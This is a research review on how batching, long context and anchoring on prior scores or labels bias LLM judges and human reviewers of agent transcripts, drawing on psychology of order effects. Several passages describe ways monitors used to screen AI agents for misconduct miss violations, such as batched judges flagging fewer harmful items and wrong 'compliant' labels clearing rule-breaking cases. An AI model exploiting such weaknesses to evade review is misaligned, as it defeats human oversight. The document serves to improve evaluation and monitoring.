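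Xie and Alanwar also stopped models partway through writing their verdicts and edited the text. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, but not the items, changed 7–23% of the next decisions. Replacing the neighboring items but not the verdicts changed 9–26%, so both affect the model's decisions. Replacing both changed 9–22%, in most cases no more than either change alone, perhaps because verdicts that don't match their items disrupt the model's judgments.

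Judging items in batches changes some verdicts systematically. When each item was judged in fifteen random batches, the majority verdict still differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases, compared with 10.9–19.8% for a single batch. The verdict on the item alone isn't necessarily better. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict agreed with the human label on more than half of the disputed items.

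Collecting more verdicts may therefore produce a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) makes a similar point about the common practice of shuffling items and combining the answers. Combining them can distort the result even if the judge is perfectly aligned with what people want, and the distortion can grow as the evaluator collects more answers.

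The direction of the systematic shift depends on the model and the task. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it judged them one at a time and 31% in batches, and Granite's figure fell from 59% to 43%. Three of the four larger models also flagged fewer in batches, by 9 to 17 percentage points. But GLM-4 flagged 48% either way, and Qwen3-4B flagged slightly more in batches. When grading student answers, Qwen3-4B marked 43% correct one at a time and 34% in batches. For a safety team that screens for misconduct in batches, the drop in flagged comments is the most worrying shift, because nobody may review what the judge doesn't flag.

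### Instructions at the start of a long conversation

In a long session, a judge's instructions can also end up far back in the conversation. Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, measured how well six models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families answered difficult multiple-choice science questions after up to 64,000 tokens of earlier conversation (a token is a word or part of a word). They tested question answering, not judging, but their conversations were much closer in length to long transcripts than those in the other experiments.

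Gemini Flash's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 12.8% after earlier questions and answers on non-science subjects such as history and law, when the task description appeared only at the beginning. Temkit cites this 73% drop in support of judging each item in a fresh conversation. But guessing among four options would give 25%, so an accuracy of 12.8% suggests that the model often failed to answer in the form the task description required. When the researchers repeated the description just before the question, accuracy recovered to 43.8%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 35.5% and recovered to 51.0%.

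Accuracy fell much less when the unrelated chat came before the question and the task description was right next to the question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 45.8% after 64,000 tokens of chat, and Claude Haiku's fell by only about one point. The large drops therefore mostly show the effect of placing the instructions far from the question. A team that sends its scoring guide once and then has a model judge many transcripts could run into this problem even if the earlier verdicts have no influence on later ones.

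### Contrast, assimilation or copying?

When people judge items in sequence, an earlier item can push the next score away, while the score they gave that item pulls the next score closer. A language model may also repeat a verdict because it learned to predict text, and patterns in text tend to continue. After nine answers of "no", another "no" is a likely continuation whatever the tenth item contains. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence for this from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), who found that example answers in a prompt bias models towards the most frequent and most recent labels.

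Chen, Liu and colleagues mostly found that the final scores in a relevance batch were lower after a run of excellent passages, whereas simple copying would have raised them. The signed *AMEL* scores also fit contrast rather than copying, with fewer "no" answers after a mostly-"no" history. "Yes" was likewise about 6 points less common after mostly-"yes" histories than after mostly-"no" ones. But most of the shift in *AMEL* fits neither contrast nor copying, because balanced histories produced it too.

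Contrast may still be hiding some copying, as it can hide assimilation in people. Xie and Alanwar's edits come close to separating the two effects. When they lowered all the earlier verdicts by one level and kept the texts the same, 8–54% of the next decisions changed, so the content of the verdicts matters. But these figures count changes in both directions, so they don't show whether lowering the earlier verdicts lowered the next one, as copying would, or raised it.

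The calibration theory of human judges doesn't apply well to a batched prompt. It assumes the judge doesn't yet know the range of performances, but a model in this format has all 25 texts before it writes the first verdict. The theory could apply to a running conversation, where the model hasn't yet received the later texts. None of these experiments tested whether models avoid extreme scores at the start of such a conversation.

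### Batches of long transcripts

All the items in the judging experiments were short. Xie and Alanwar used student answers of at most 420 characters, including the question and the reference answer. Few developers would put 25 long agent runs into one prompt, and that much text would exceed many models' context windows. Developers are more likely to have a model give one transcript several scores, compare a few attempts at the same task in one conversation, or label every step of a run in a single pass.

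Asking for several scores at once can cause similar problems. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that checked one criterion per call with judges that checked a whole list. Checking the whole list at once reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings and agreement between repeated calls in seven of eight. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accepted more criteria as met, whether or not they were. The changes for GPT-OSS-20B were smaller.

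When a language model labels every step of an agent run in one pass, each label becomes part of the input for the next. If the model marks steps 1 to 9 as harmless, its input for step 10 includes those nine labels. Some dependence on earlier steps is legitimate, but the labels are not part of what the agent did. A team could check their influence by changing only the earlier labels and recording whether the label on step 10 changes and in which direction.

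## Anchoring on an earlier score or label

A reviewer would have given an agent run a 7 out of 10, but sees that a colleague gave it a 3 and gives it a 5 instead. This is anchoring, because the score moved toward the colleague's. A contrast effect would have pushed it above 7. In transcript review, the anchor is usually an earlier score or label for the same transcript, whereas the earlier verdicts in Temkit's *AMEL* conversations were about other items.

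### When moving towards an earlier score is reasonable

An earlier score can be good evidence. Suppose neither reviewer is biased and their errors are unrelated. The most accurate estimate of the run's quality then gives the colleague's score a weight of

w = variance of own errors / (variance of own errors + variance of colleague's errors).

If the two scores are equally accurate, w is 1/2 and the best estimate is 5. If the colleague's errors have three times the variance, w is 1/4 and the best estimate is 6. If the colleague's number is random, w should be zero and the score should stay at 7. A shift towards an earlier score is therefore a bias only to the extent that it exceeds what that score's reliability justifies.

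Even when an earlier score is reliable, anchoring on it makes a second opinion less useful. If two reviewers would independently score a transcript 3 and 7, the average is 5. If the second reviewer sees the 3 first and gives a 5 instead of a 7, the average falls to 4, and the first reviewer's opinion has counted three times as much as the second's. The reviewers also appear to disagree by only two points, not four.

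### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

An experimenter can rule out reasonable use of evidence by showing people a number that is obviously uninformative. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65.

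The anchoring index expresses the size of this effect:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. A negative index means the higher anchor led to lower estimates, which is called contrast.

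The index doesn't show whether the high or the low anchor shifted estimates more. Measuring that requires a group with no anchor, which Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) added in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates so that they could pool questions about different quantities.

### Two explanations

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the anchor, move towards a better answer and stop too soon. They found the same pattern when people produced the starting point themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written from 1 up to 8. The first few multiplications give a larger number in the descending version. The median estimate was 2,250 for that version and 512 for the ascending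 one, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

The main alternative is Strack and Mussweiler's theory of selective retrieval of evidence, summarized in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025). People who consider whether the answer could be 65% think of facts that would make 65% plausible, and they still have those facts in mind when they give an estimate.

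If anchoring comes from insufficient adjustment, a reviewer who sees an earlier score of 3 raises it until it seems defensible and stops at 5, for example. If it comes from selective retrieval, the reviewer reads the run looking for what went wrong, and a run of a hundred steps will nearly always contain some mistake. Hiding the earlier score just before the reviewer fills in the form would then be too late, because the reviewer has already read the run with that score in mind.

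If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too early, extra effort should reduce it and distraction should increase it. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) repeated three influential experiments with a total of 657 people, using both anchors supplied by the experimenter and anchors people generated themselves. They found anchoring again, but no evidence that a warning, a distracting mental task or how much a person enjoys hard thinking changed it for either kind of anchor. This weakens one line of support for the adjustment theory but does not establish the other theory.

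### Which numbers work as anchors, and on whom

The basic effect is among the most reliable in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average of 0.825 on a scale much like Cohen's d, and the effect remained large after a correction for unpublished null results. Individual studies differed widely, however. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

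Numbers that merely happen to be in view anchor judgments much less. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports reduced or null effects for them, and Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) and experiments by David Shanks and colleagues support a similar conclusion. A ticket number or step count on the reviewer's screen is therefore probably harmless. An earlier score is more likely to influence reviewers, because they can hardly avoid comparing it with their own opinion.

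Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) cites reviews that found anchoring in criminal sentencing, negotiation, financial markets and property valuation, despite expertise and incentives to be accurate. Teams also can't easily select raters who resist anchors. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber et al.) concluded from a meta-analysis of more than 50,000 anchored estimates that existing measures of a person's susceptibility are not dependable.

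### People who check a model's suggested labels

The anchor a transcript reviewer sees may be a colleague's score, the LLM judge score used to select the transcript for reading, or the history of an answer that an agent has revised. Often it is a label that a model has already filled in, as in Zhao and colleagues' study of failed coding runs.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much such labels influence people. In the study, 410 crowdworkers labeled excerpts from recorded group conversations, averaging 592 characters. In the main experiment, workers labeled 200 excerpts from discussions in New York, choosing from 20 themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

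Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. When people saw GPT-4's labels first, the crowd chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4's labels rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted the suggested labels in advance. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. People worked no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident.

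The themes were open to interpretation, so some of the shift toward the suggested labels may have been reasonable. Annotators had 20 labels to keep in mind, and a suggestion can remind them of one they had overlooked. The experiment can't distinguish this help from anchoring because nobody knows the correct labels.

A model can score much higher when developers test it against labels that people chose after seeing its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues calculated GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unassisted people and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79. A team that has people approve an LLM judge's draft verdicts, and then reports how well the judge agrees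 with people, will get a similarly inflated result.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), by much of the team behind the tweet study, tested people on questions with definite right answers. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which people had to mark right or wrong. The researchers had written the statements and deliberately made some of them wrong. They varied three things: whether people had to supply the right figure when they rejected a suggestion, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would receive a bonus.

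Requiring people to supply the right figure when they rejected a suggestion made them reject fewer. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy did not fall (it was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared in the regression). The two kinds of mistake are rarely equally serious for a safety team. If a reviewer can accept "no violation" with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it, more violations will probably get through. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people flag errors and correct them, so that disagreeing takes no more effort than agreeing.

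The first three suggestions made no difference to how people treated the next seven, and neither did the bonus. Only 1,230 of the participants answered the attitude survey, but among them, people who were skeptical of AI caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall than people who liked it. People caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of errors that broke one of the task's definitions. Judging a transcript against a long policy is more like catching the second kind of error.

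Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not measure anchoring itself. Someone who accepted a wrong figure may have relied on the suggestion, or may have misread the table and would have written the same figure without it.

### Anchoring in language models

Several studies of anchoring in language models have used questions with numerical answers. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 forecasting questions from an online game, about topics such as share prices and the weather. Each question came with a low or a high hint. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who answered the same questions.

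Many of the hints were real evidence, though. A share's lowest and highest prices last week are relevant to forecasting its price next week. Other hints were predictions that Lou and Sun treat as expert opinions, and the models followed these most closely. On one question where two such predictions differed by 16, GPT-4o's average answers differed by 15.3. When Lou and Sun told the model to ignore the prediction, the gap was 15.6. A model with little other information may reasonably copy a forecast, but it should not do so after being told to ignore it.

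Huang and colleagues wrote 100 questions and tested eleven models on them. For 60 of the questions, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than an anchor. The anchoring index averaged 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers put the usual range for people at 0.4 to 0.6. The other 40 questions each followed an irrelevant sentence. For example, a sentence about a slot machine stopping on 114 came before a question about the weight of a pelican. By the researchers' criteria, these sentences affected answers to 5% of the questions for Qwen3-235B, 13% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3.2 1B. In this respect, the stronger models resembled people, who mostly disregard a number that has nothing to do with the question.

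Over both kinds of question, the share of answers that counted as anchored ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B to 61% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. These shares may be somewhat too high because Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of the index, so an answer that moved away from the anchor could count as anchored. For the irrelevant sentences, they also counted a large enough change in either direction.

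Huang and colleagues also looked for the effect inside Llama 3.1 8B, using ten questions. They disrupted the model's internal processing of each question, then restored the original activity at one word and one layer at a time and measured how much this brought back the original answer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the first half of the model's 32 layers, and no more than the words naming the subject of the question. They conclude that anchoring is shallow, so later reasoning can dilute it. The two reasoning models they tested had the lowest shares of anchored questions, which fits this conclusion, but ten questions in one small model are weak evidence for a general mechanism.

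### Prior scores in a judge's prompt

Kapetanovic and colleagues at the communications company Infobip tested anchoring when a model scores a text with an earlier score in its prompt. The earlier score can be there when software sends an answer back for revision until a judge accepts it. In their test, the judge scored texts from 0 to 5, and texts needed at least a 4 to be accepted.

The prompt had three versions. The first contained the task, the answer and the scoring guide. The second added a note that the answer was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. They used only low scores because an accepted answer would not have come back for revision.

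GPT-5.2 was told to write competently but not exceptionally, and it produced 20 answers, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The answers were identical in all three versions of the prompt. Eight models judged each answer 100 times per version at each of four randomness settings. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the third version of the prompt with the first.

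| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
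| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Scores fell by more than chance would explain in seven of the eight models, although the drop was tiny in two of those seven. The intervals come from resampling the 20 texts, not the individual calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5's interval is wide because the effect varied a great deal between texts. Larger models were not consistently less affected. Among the Llama models, the smallest model's scores moved most and the middle one's moved least.

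The average drop was 0.05 points for code review and about 0.3 for each other kind of task. Perhaps a judge relies less on an earlier opinion when it can check the work directly, but five texts per category are too few to establish that.

Another possible explanation is that good texts start near the top of the scale, where scores have more room to fall than to rise. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 60 combinations of judge and text with an ordinary average between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points, so limited room to rise can't explain the whole effect.

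### A pull towards the number, or a penalty for having a history?

A low prior score could lower a verdict in two ways. The judge may move part of the way towards the number, in which case a 1.0 should lower the verdict more than a 3.9. Or the judge may mark down any answer that failed before, whatever its score. Only the first is anchoring in the strict sense, and the averages in the table are not enough to distinguish the two.

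Two smaller tests with GPT-4.1 give conflicting evidence on this. The first used a piece of creative writing on which the effect was strong. Its average score was 5.00 without history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with a prior score. The probability that the score would begin with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100%, with little difference between prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like pattern, in which the presence of the history matters more than the number in it. But if every score begins with a 4 and the average is 4.36, the judge must be using decimals, so the first digit would not show whether a prior score had moved the verdict from 4.2 to 4.5.

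In the second test, on a summary about relativity, the prior score clearly affected the new one, which rose by 0.27 for each extra point. The prior scores averaged 2.475, which is 1.77 below the 4.245 that GPT-4.1 gave without any history. With the history, its score dropped by 0.43, or 24% of that gap. Both results are consistent with GPT-4.1 moving about a quarter of the way towards the earlier score, a little less than people did in the wheel experiment.

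### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns against company rules. People had labeled each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, based on Llama 3 8B, had been right in 219 cases and wrong in 222.

GPT-4.1 judged the 222 failures again. It corrected 48 (21.62%) when it saw only the case, 51 (22.97%) when it also saw a revision note, and 25 (11.26%) when it saw the classifier's wrong label too. The note alone made little difference, so the label is the most likely cause of the drop, although the attempt number could have contributed.

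For the 219 cases that the classifier had got right, the researchers supplied a wrong label chosen at random. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without the label, it switched to the wrong label in the prompt on 17 (10.18%). All 219 cases were drifting or prohibited, so about half the wrong labels must have been "compliant". Those are the dangerous ones for a safety reviewer, because they clear something that breaks the rules.

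These figures measure how strongly a wrong label influences the judge. They don't measure the net effect of displaying labels in practice, because every label in the experiment was wrong. In a real system many labels would be right, and their influence would sometimes prevent the judge from making a mistake. Displaying labels probably does more harm than good if the classifier is right only half the time, but it might not if the classifier is very accurate.

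### Step-by-step reasoning and a warning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two prompt changes with GPT-4.1. In one, they required the judge to analyze the answer criterion by criterion before scoring it. In the other, they told the judge to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. In each table cell, the first figure is the result without the history and the second is the result with it.

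| Prompt | Average score for the summary | Errors corrected (222 cases) | Accuracy (219 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 4.25, 3.82 | 21.6%, 11.3% | 76.3%, 68.5% |
| Step by step | 4.46, 3.83 | 36.9%, 22.5% | 68.0%, 62.6% |
| Warning | 4.50, 4.04 | 29.7%, 22.5% | 74.4%, 74.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning increased the drop in scores from 0.43 to 0.63 points, and the warning left it about the same, at 0.46. With the warning, GPT-4.1 still scored summaries lower when they came with a prior score, but the new score no longer depended on whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9.

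The warning worked better on the labeling task. Accuracy on the 219 cases stayed at 74.4% with or without the wrong label, and only 7 of 163 correct verdicts changed to the label supplied. But among the 222 failures, a wrong label reduced corrections from 29.7% to 22.5% despite the warning. Step-by-step reasoning raised the number of corrections and lowered accuracy on the other cases, whether or not a label was present, so it changed the judge's verdicts in general but didn't make them more independent of the label.

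Lou and Sun had also found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the hint helped GPT-4 or GPT-4o. When Huang and colleagues had models set out a standard for their answer before rethinking the question, the share of anchored questions fell from 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B but stayed at about 40% for Qwen2.5 7B. Models trained to reason can also be anchored, as DeepSeek-R1's drop of 0.27 points shows. Withholding the earlier score prevents a judge from moving towards it, while an instruction that helps on one task may not help on another.

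### How far the results apply to long transcripts

The texts in these experiments were short. The plain prompt for the summary about relativity averaged about 400 tokens, including the scoring guide, while a long agent run can be hundreds of times that length. No judge in these studies evaluated a whole conversation. All eight judges date from 2024 or 2025.

Anchoring could be stronger for longer transcripts. A person who has skimmed a 200-step run is less sure of their opinion than they would be after reading a short summary, and by the formula for w, a less certain reviewer should rationally give an earlier score more weight. Checking that score against a long transcript also takes far more work. But a single line with a score may influence a model less when 50,000 tokens of transcript surround it. No experiment here shows which effect is larger.

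The scoring experiment used only low prior scores, so it doesn't show whether a 4.9 would raise a verdict as much as a 1.5 lowers it. Teams worried about missed misconduct need to know how reassuring scores affect judges at least as much as how harsh ones do.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also did not tell the judge that the prior scores were random. A judge that treated them as honest assessments had some reason to be cautious, but the reason was weak, because the note presented the answer as a revision and the prior score would have belonged to an earlier draft. The labeling results are harder to justify, because the case itself had not changed. Some teams use the same effect deliberately when they put scored reference examples in the prompt to fix the meaning of the scale.

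The experiment also lacked a control prompt that kept the same format but replaced the score with an irrelevant number. A team testing its own judge could add one by having the judge score the same transcripts with no history, with only a revision note and attempt number, with an unrelated number such as a ticket number, with a low prior score, and with a high prior score. The judge's anchoring index is the difference between the scores it gives in the last two conditions, divided by the difference between the two prior scores. If scores already drop with only the revision note and attempt number, that drop is a penalty for having a history, and removing only the prior score would not fix it.

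## How people weigh the early and late turns of one conversation

A reviewer who sees no earlier score still forms an opinion from the first few turns of a transcript, and that opinion can affect how they judge the rest. Psychologists have several accounts of how people combine a series of impressions into one verdict, and these accounts predict quite different scores for the same conversation with a bad turn.

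### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published their belief-adjustment model in 1992. In this model, a person starts with an opinion and revises it as evidence arrives. White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, restate the updating equation as

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k × [s(x_k) − R].

Here S_k is the person's opinion after k pieces of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, s(x_k) is the value of the newest piece, R is the reference point the person compares it with, and w_k is the weight of the adjustment. When people rate something on a scale, such as the quality of a conversation, the reference point is their current opinion, so R = S_(k−1). Each new turn then moves the opinion part of the way towards that turn's value.

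The weight depends on the current opinion:

w_k = α × S_(k−1) if the new turn is no better than the current opinion,

w_k = β × (1 − S_(k−1)) if it is better.

The constants α and β run from 0 to 1 and measure how sensitive the person is to bad and good evidence, respectively. Bad evidence lowers a high opinion more than a low one, and good evidence raises a high opinion less than a low one. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

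Suppose a reader starts at 0.5, a good turn scores 0.8, a bad turn scores 0.2, and α and β are both 1. If the good turn comes first, the reader's opinion rises to 0.65. The bad turn then has a weight of 0.65, and the final opinion is 0.65 + 0.65 × (0.2 − 0.65) = 0.36. If the bad turn comes first, the opinion falls to 0.35, the good turn has a weight of 0.65, and the final opinion is 0.35 + 0.65 × (0.8 − 0.35) = 0.64. The two orders leave the reader on opposite sides of the midpoint, each time closer to the score of the turn that came last.

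When the question is whether something is true, such as whether an agent broke the rules, the model sets R to zero and counts each piece of evidence for or against the claim. If all the evidence points the same way, the order makes no difference. For example, an item that removes 20% of the belief and one that removes 50% leave 40% of it in either order. If one item of strength p supports the claim and one of strength n opposes it, the two orders produce final beliefs that differ by α × β × p × n, and the later item always has the advantage.

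Experiments broadly support these predictions. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency when the evidence conflicted, and stronger recency when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the formula implies. Recency persisted even after training designed to help participants understand the task. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), people classified planes as hostile or commercial from two clues, the route and the identification signal. Order still affected their beliefs after they had practiced on a series of examples. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies the model to auditors, who gather evidence piece by piece and revise an opinion as they go, which is fairly close to reading an agent run. The plane task had only two clues, though, so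 its results may not carry over to a run of two hundred steps.

So far the person has updated after every item, which Hogarth and Einhorn call a step-by-step process. In an end-of-sequence process, the person judges only once, after seeing everything. One version of their equation for this case is

final opinion = s(x_1) + w × [s(x_2, …, x_n) − R],

where s(x_2, …, x_n) is the combined value of everything after the first item. The first item is the anchor, and the person makes one adjustment for the rest. If R is again the anchor and the later turns count equally, a reader of a six-turn conversation needs w = 5/6 to give every turn the same weight. A smaller adjustment gives the first turn too much influence, which is primacy.

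Hogarth and Einhorn linked single final judgments with primacy and repeated judgments with recency, but they also found recency more common in complex tasks, and judging a long transcript is surely complex. Readers asked for only one score at the end may still revise their opinion as they go, and those who do may show recency.

### First impressions and final moments

The classic evidence for primacy comes from Solomon Asch's *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946). Asch read people a list describing someone as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and read others the same list in reverse. The impression was more favorable when the good traits came first. Asch thought the early traits changed the meaning of the later ones, so that stubbornness sounds like determination in someone already known to be intelligent. In a transcript, an agent's long pause to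 ask questions might likewise seem diligent to a reader who has seen it do careful work, but confused to one who has seen it blunder.

Primacy isn't specific to judgments of personality. *Number averaging behavior* reports it in people's averages of numbers and cites earlier work that found it with words for foods. It also cites Hendrick and Costantini's conclusion that primacy generally appears only when people give one final response after seeing the whole set. When people had to respond in other ways, Hendrick and Costantini found either recency or no order effect. This agrees with Hogarth and Einhorn's distinction, and it means that a rating form can influence whether the early or late turns of a conversation count more.

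The peak-end rule, which comes from research on how people remember experiences, holds that a person's overall rating of an experience is close to the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end. It also holds that the length of the experience hardly matters, which psychologists call duration neglect. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this for 60 seconds and then for 30 more, as the water became slightly warmer but stayed unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, about two thirds of the 32 participants chose the longer one, which involved more pain in total but ended less painfully.

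A meta-analysis by Balca Alaybek and colleagues, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022), found that the peak-end average strongly predicts overall ratings and that duration has almost no effect. However, a plain average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well. The two averages are similar in most experiences, so a good fit for the peak-end rule doesn't show that people ignore the other moments.

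A person reading a transcript isn't in pain and can scroll back to reread early turns. The rule may apply better to someone who reads a long transcript once and scores it from memory than to someone who scores it with the text open.

### What each account predicts for one bad turn

The table uses a six-turn conversation in which five turns are worth 0.8 and one is worth 0.2. The step-by-step reader starts at 0.5, with α and β equal to 1. The end-of-sequence reader starts at the first turn's value and adjusts halfway towards the average of the other turns. For the peak-end rule, the bad turn counts as the peak.

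| Account | Bad turn first | Bad turn third | Bad turn last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Belief adjustment, step by step | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Belief adjustment, one final judgment | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Peak-end rule | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The sizes depend heavily on the chosen constants. If α and β are 0.5 instead of 1, the step-by-step gap between a bad first turn and a bad last turn shrinks from 0.43 to 0.16. The patterns are more informative than the sizes. Step-by-step updating and the peak-end rule both predict the lowest score for a bad ending, so comparing a bad first turn with a bad last turn can't distinguish them. They differ on a bad middle turn, which step-by-step updating barely penalizes and the peak-end rule penalizes as heavily as a bad opening.

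The accounts also make different predictions for longer conversations. Suppose the bad turn is still third, but twenty more good turns follow before the end. The peak-end prediction stays at 0.50, while the other three rise to between 0.78 and 0.80. A single serious lapse in a long agent run will therefore keep its effect on the verdict if people follow the peak-end rule, but a long stretch of competent work will outweigh it if they update step by step.

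Applying the peak-end rule to transcripts also requires deciding which moment counts as the peak, because a conversation can have a best moment as well as a worst one. A rater looking for misconduct will probably treat the worst turn as the peak, while someone choosing the more helpful of two assistants might instead remember an especially good answer.

These are predictions about what people do, and an unequal weight can be justified when later turns depend on earlier ones.

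### Ratings that rise or fall over a conversation

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, collected human ratings turn by turn in a much longer conversation, a negotiation training exercise in which the learner talks to a virtual character. They took the character's 23 scripted replies along the best path through the exercise and had a fine-tuned Llama 3 model write an alternative to each.

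Pilot tests suggested that judging all 23 pairs would tire people out, so each of the 38 raters judged 11 or 12 of them. At each turn, raters saw two replies in random order and chose the one that fitted better. Afterwards they saw the pairs again in context and scored every reply on measures such as naturalness, consistency with the conversation and overall quality.

Scores for the human-written replies rose slightly as the conversation went on, while scores for the model's replies fell. On the five-point scale for overall quality, the gap shifted toward the human-written replies by 0.029 points per turn, or about 0.64 points from the first rated turn to the last. Lu and colleagues also report that ratings rose over turns on average, but this may be true only of the human-written replies. When a regression lets the trend differ between two groups, the coefficient for turn often describes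 only the reference group, and the falling scores for the model's replies suggest that the human-written replies were the reference group here.

The raters' choices did not clearly confirm the widening gap. Raters preferred the human-written reply at 20 of the 23 turns, but the model's share of choices varied from 5% at turn 12 to 68% at turn 19, with no statistically significant trend (p = 0.504). The results may differ partly because the analysis of choices used one number per turn, while the regression on scores used 874 sets of ratings. The regression allowed for differences between raters but apparently not for differences between the 46 individual replies, so a few weak late replies from the model could make the trend in scores look far more certain than it is.

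Even a certain trend could come from position instead of quality, as in a jury's session with a fixed running order. In a simple model,

rating at turn t = quality of the reply at turn t + effect of position t + random error.

If every rater sees the reply to turn 19 only at turn 19, we can estimate only the sum of the first two terms, no matter how many raters there are.

Having two kinds of reply at each turn helps somewhat to separate changes in the raters from changes in the replies. If raters had simply become stricter or more tired, both kinds should have lost points, but one kind's scores rose while the other's fell. Raters could still have changed in a way that affected the two differently. For example, after a dozen side-by-side comparisons, they may have learned to recognize the model's style and marked it down. The most likely explanation is still that the model's replies got worse,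 but the experiment wasn't designed to rule out the alternative.

The scores are also for individual turns, so they don't show how much the late turns would have counted if raters had given the whole negotiation one score.

### The same utterances in order and shuffled

A researcher might try to remove position effects by shuffling the turns. Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019), in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, compared ratings of the same speech in its original order and in shuffled order. Twenty-eight people recorded monologues on emotional questions, such as what they would save from a burning house. The researchers cut the recordings into utterances of about 12 seconds and used 2,574 of them.

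Some crowdworkers heard the utterances from one answer in their original order, while others heard utterances from all the speakers in random order. In each condition, eight workers rated how excited and how positive the speaker sounded in each utterance, and they could not change earlier ratings.

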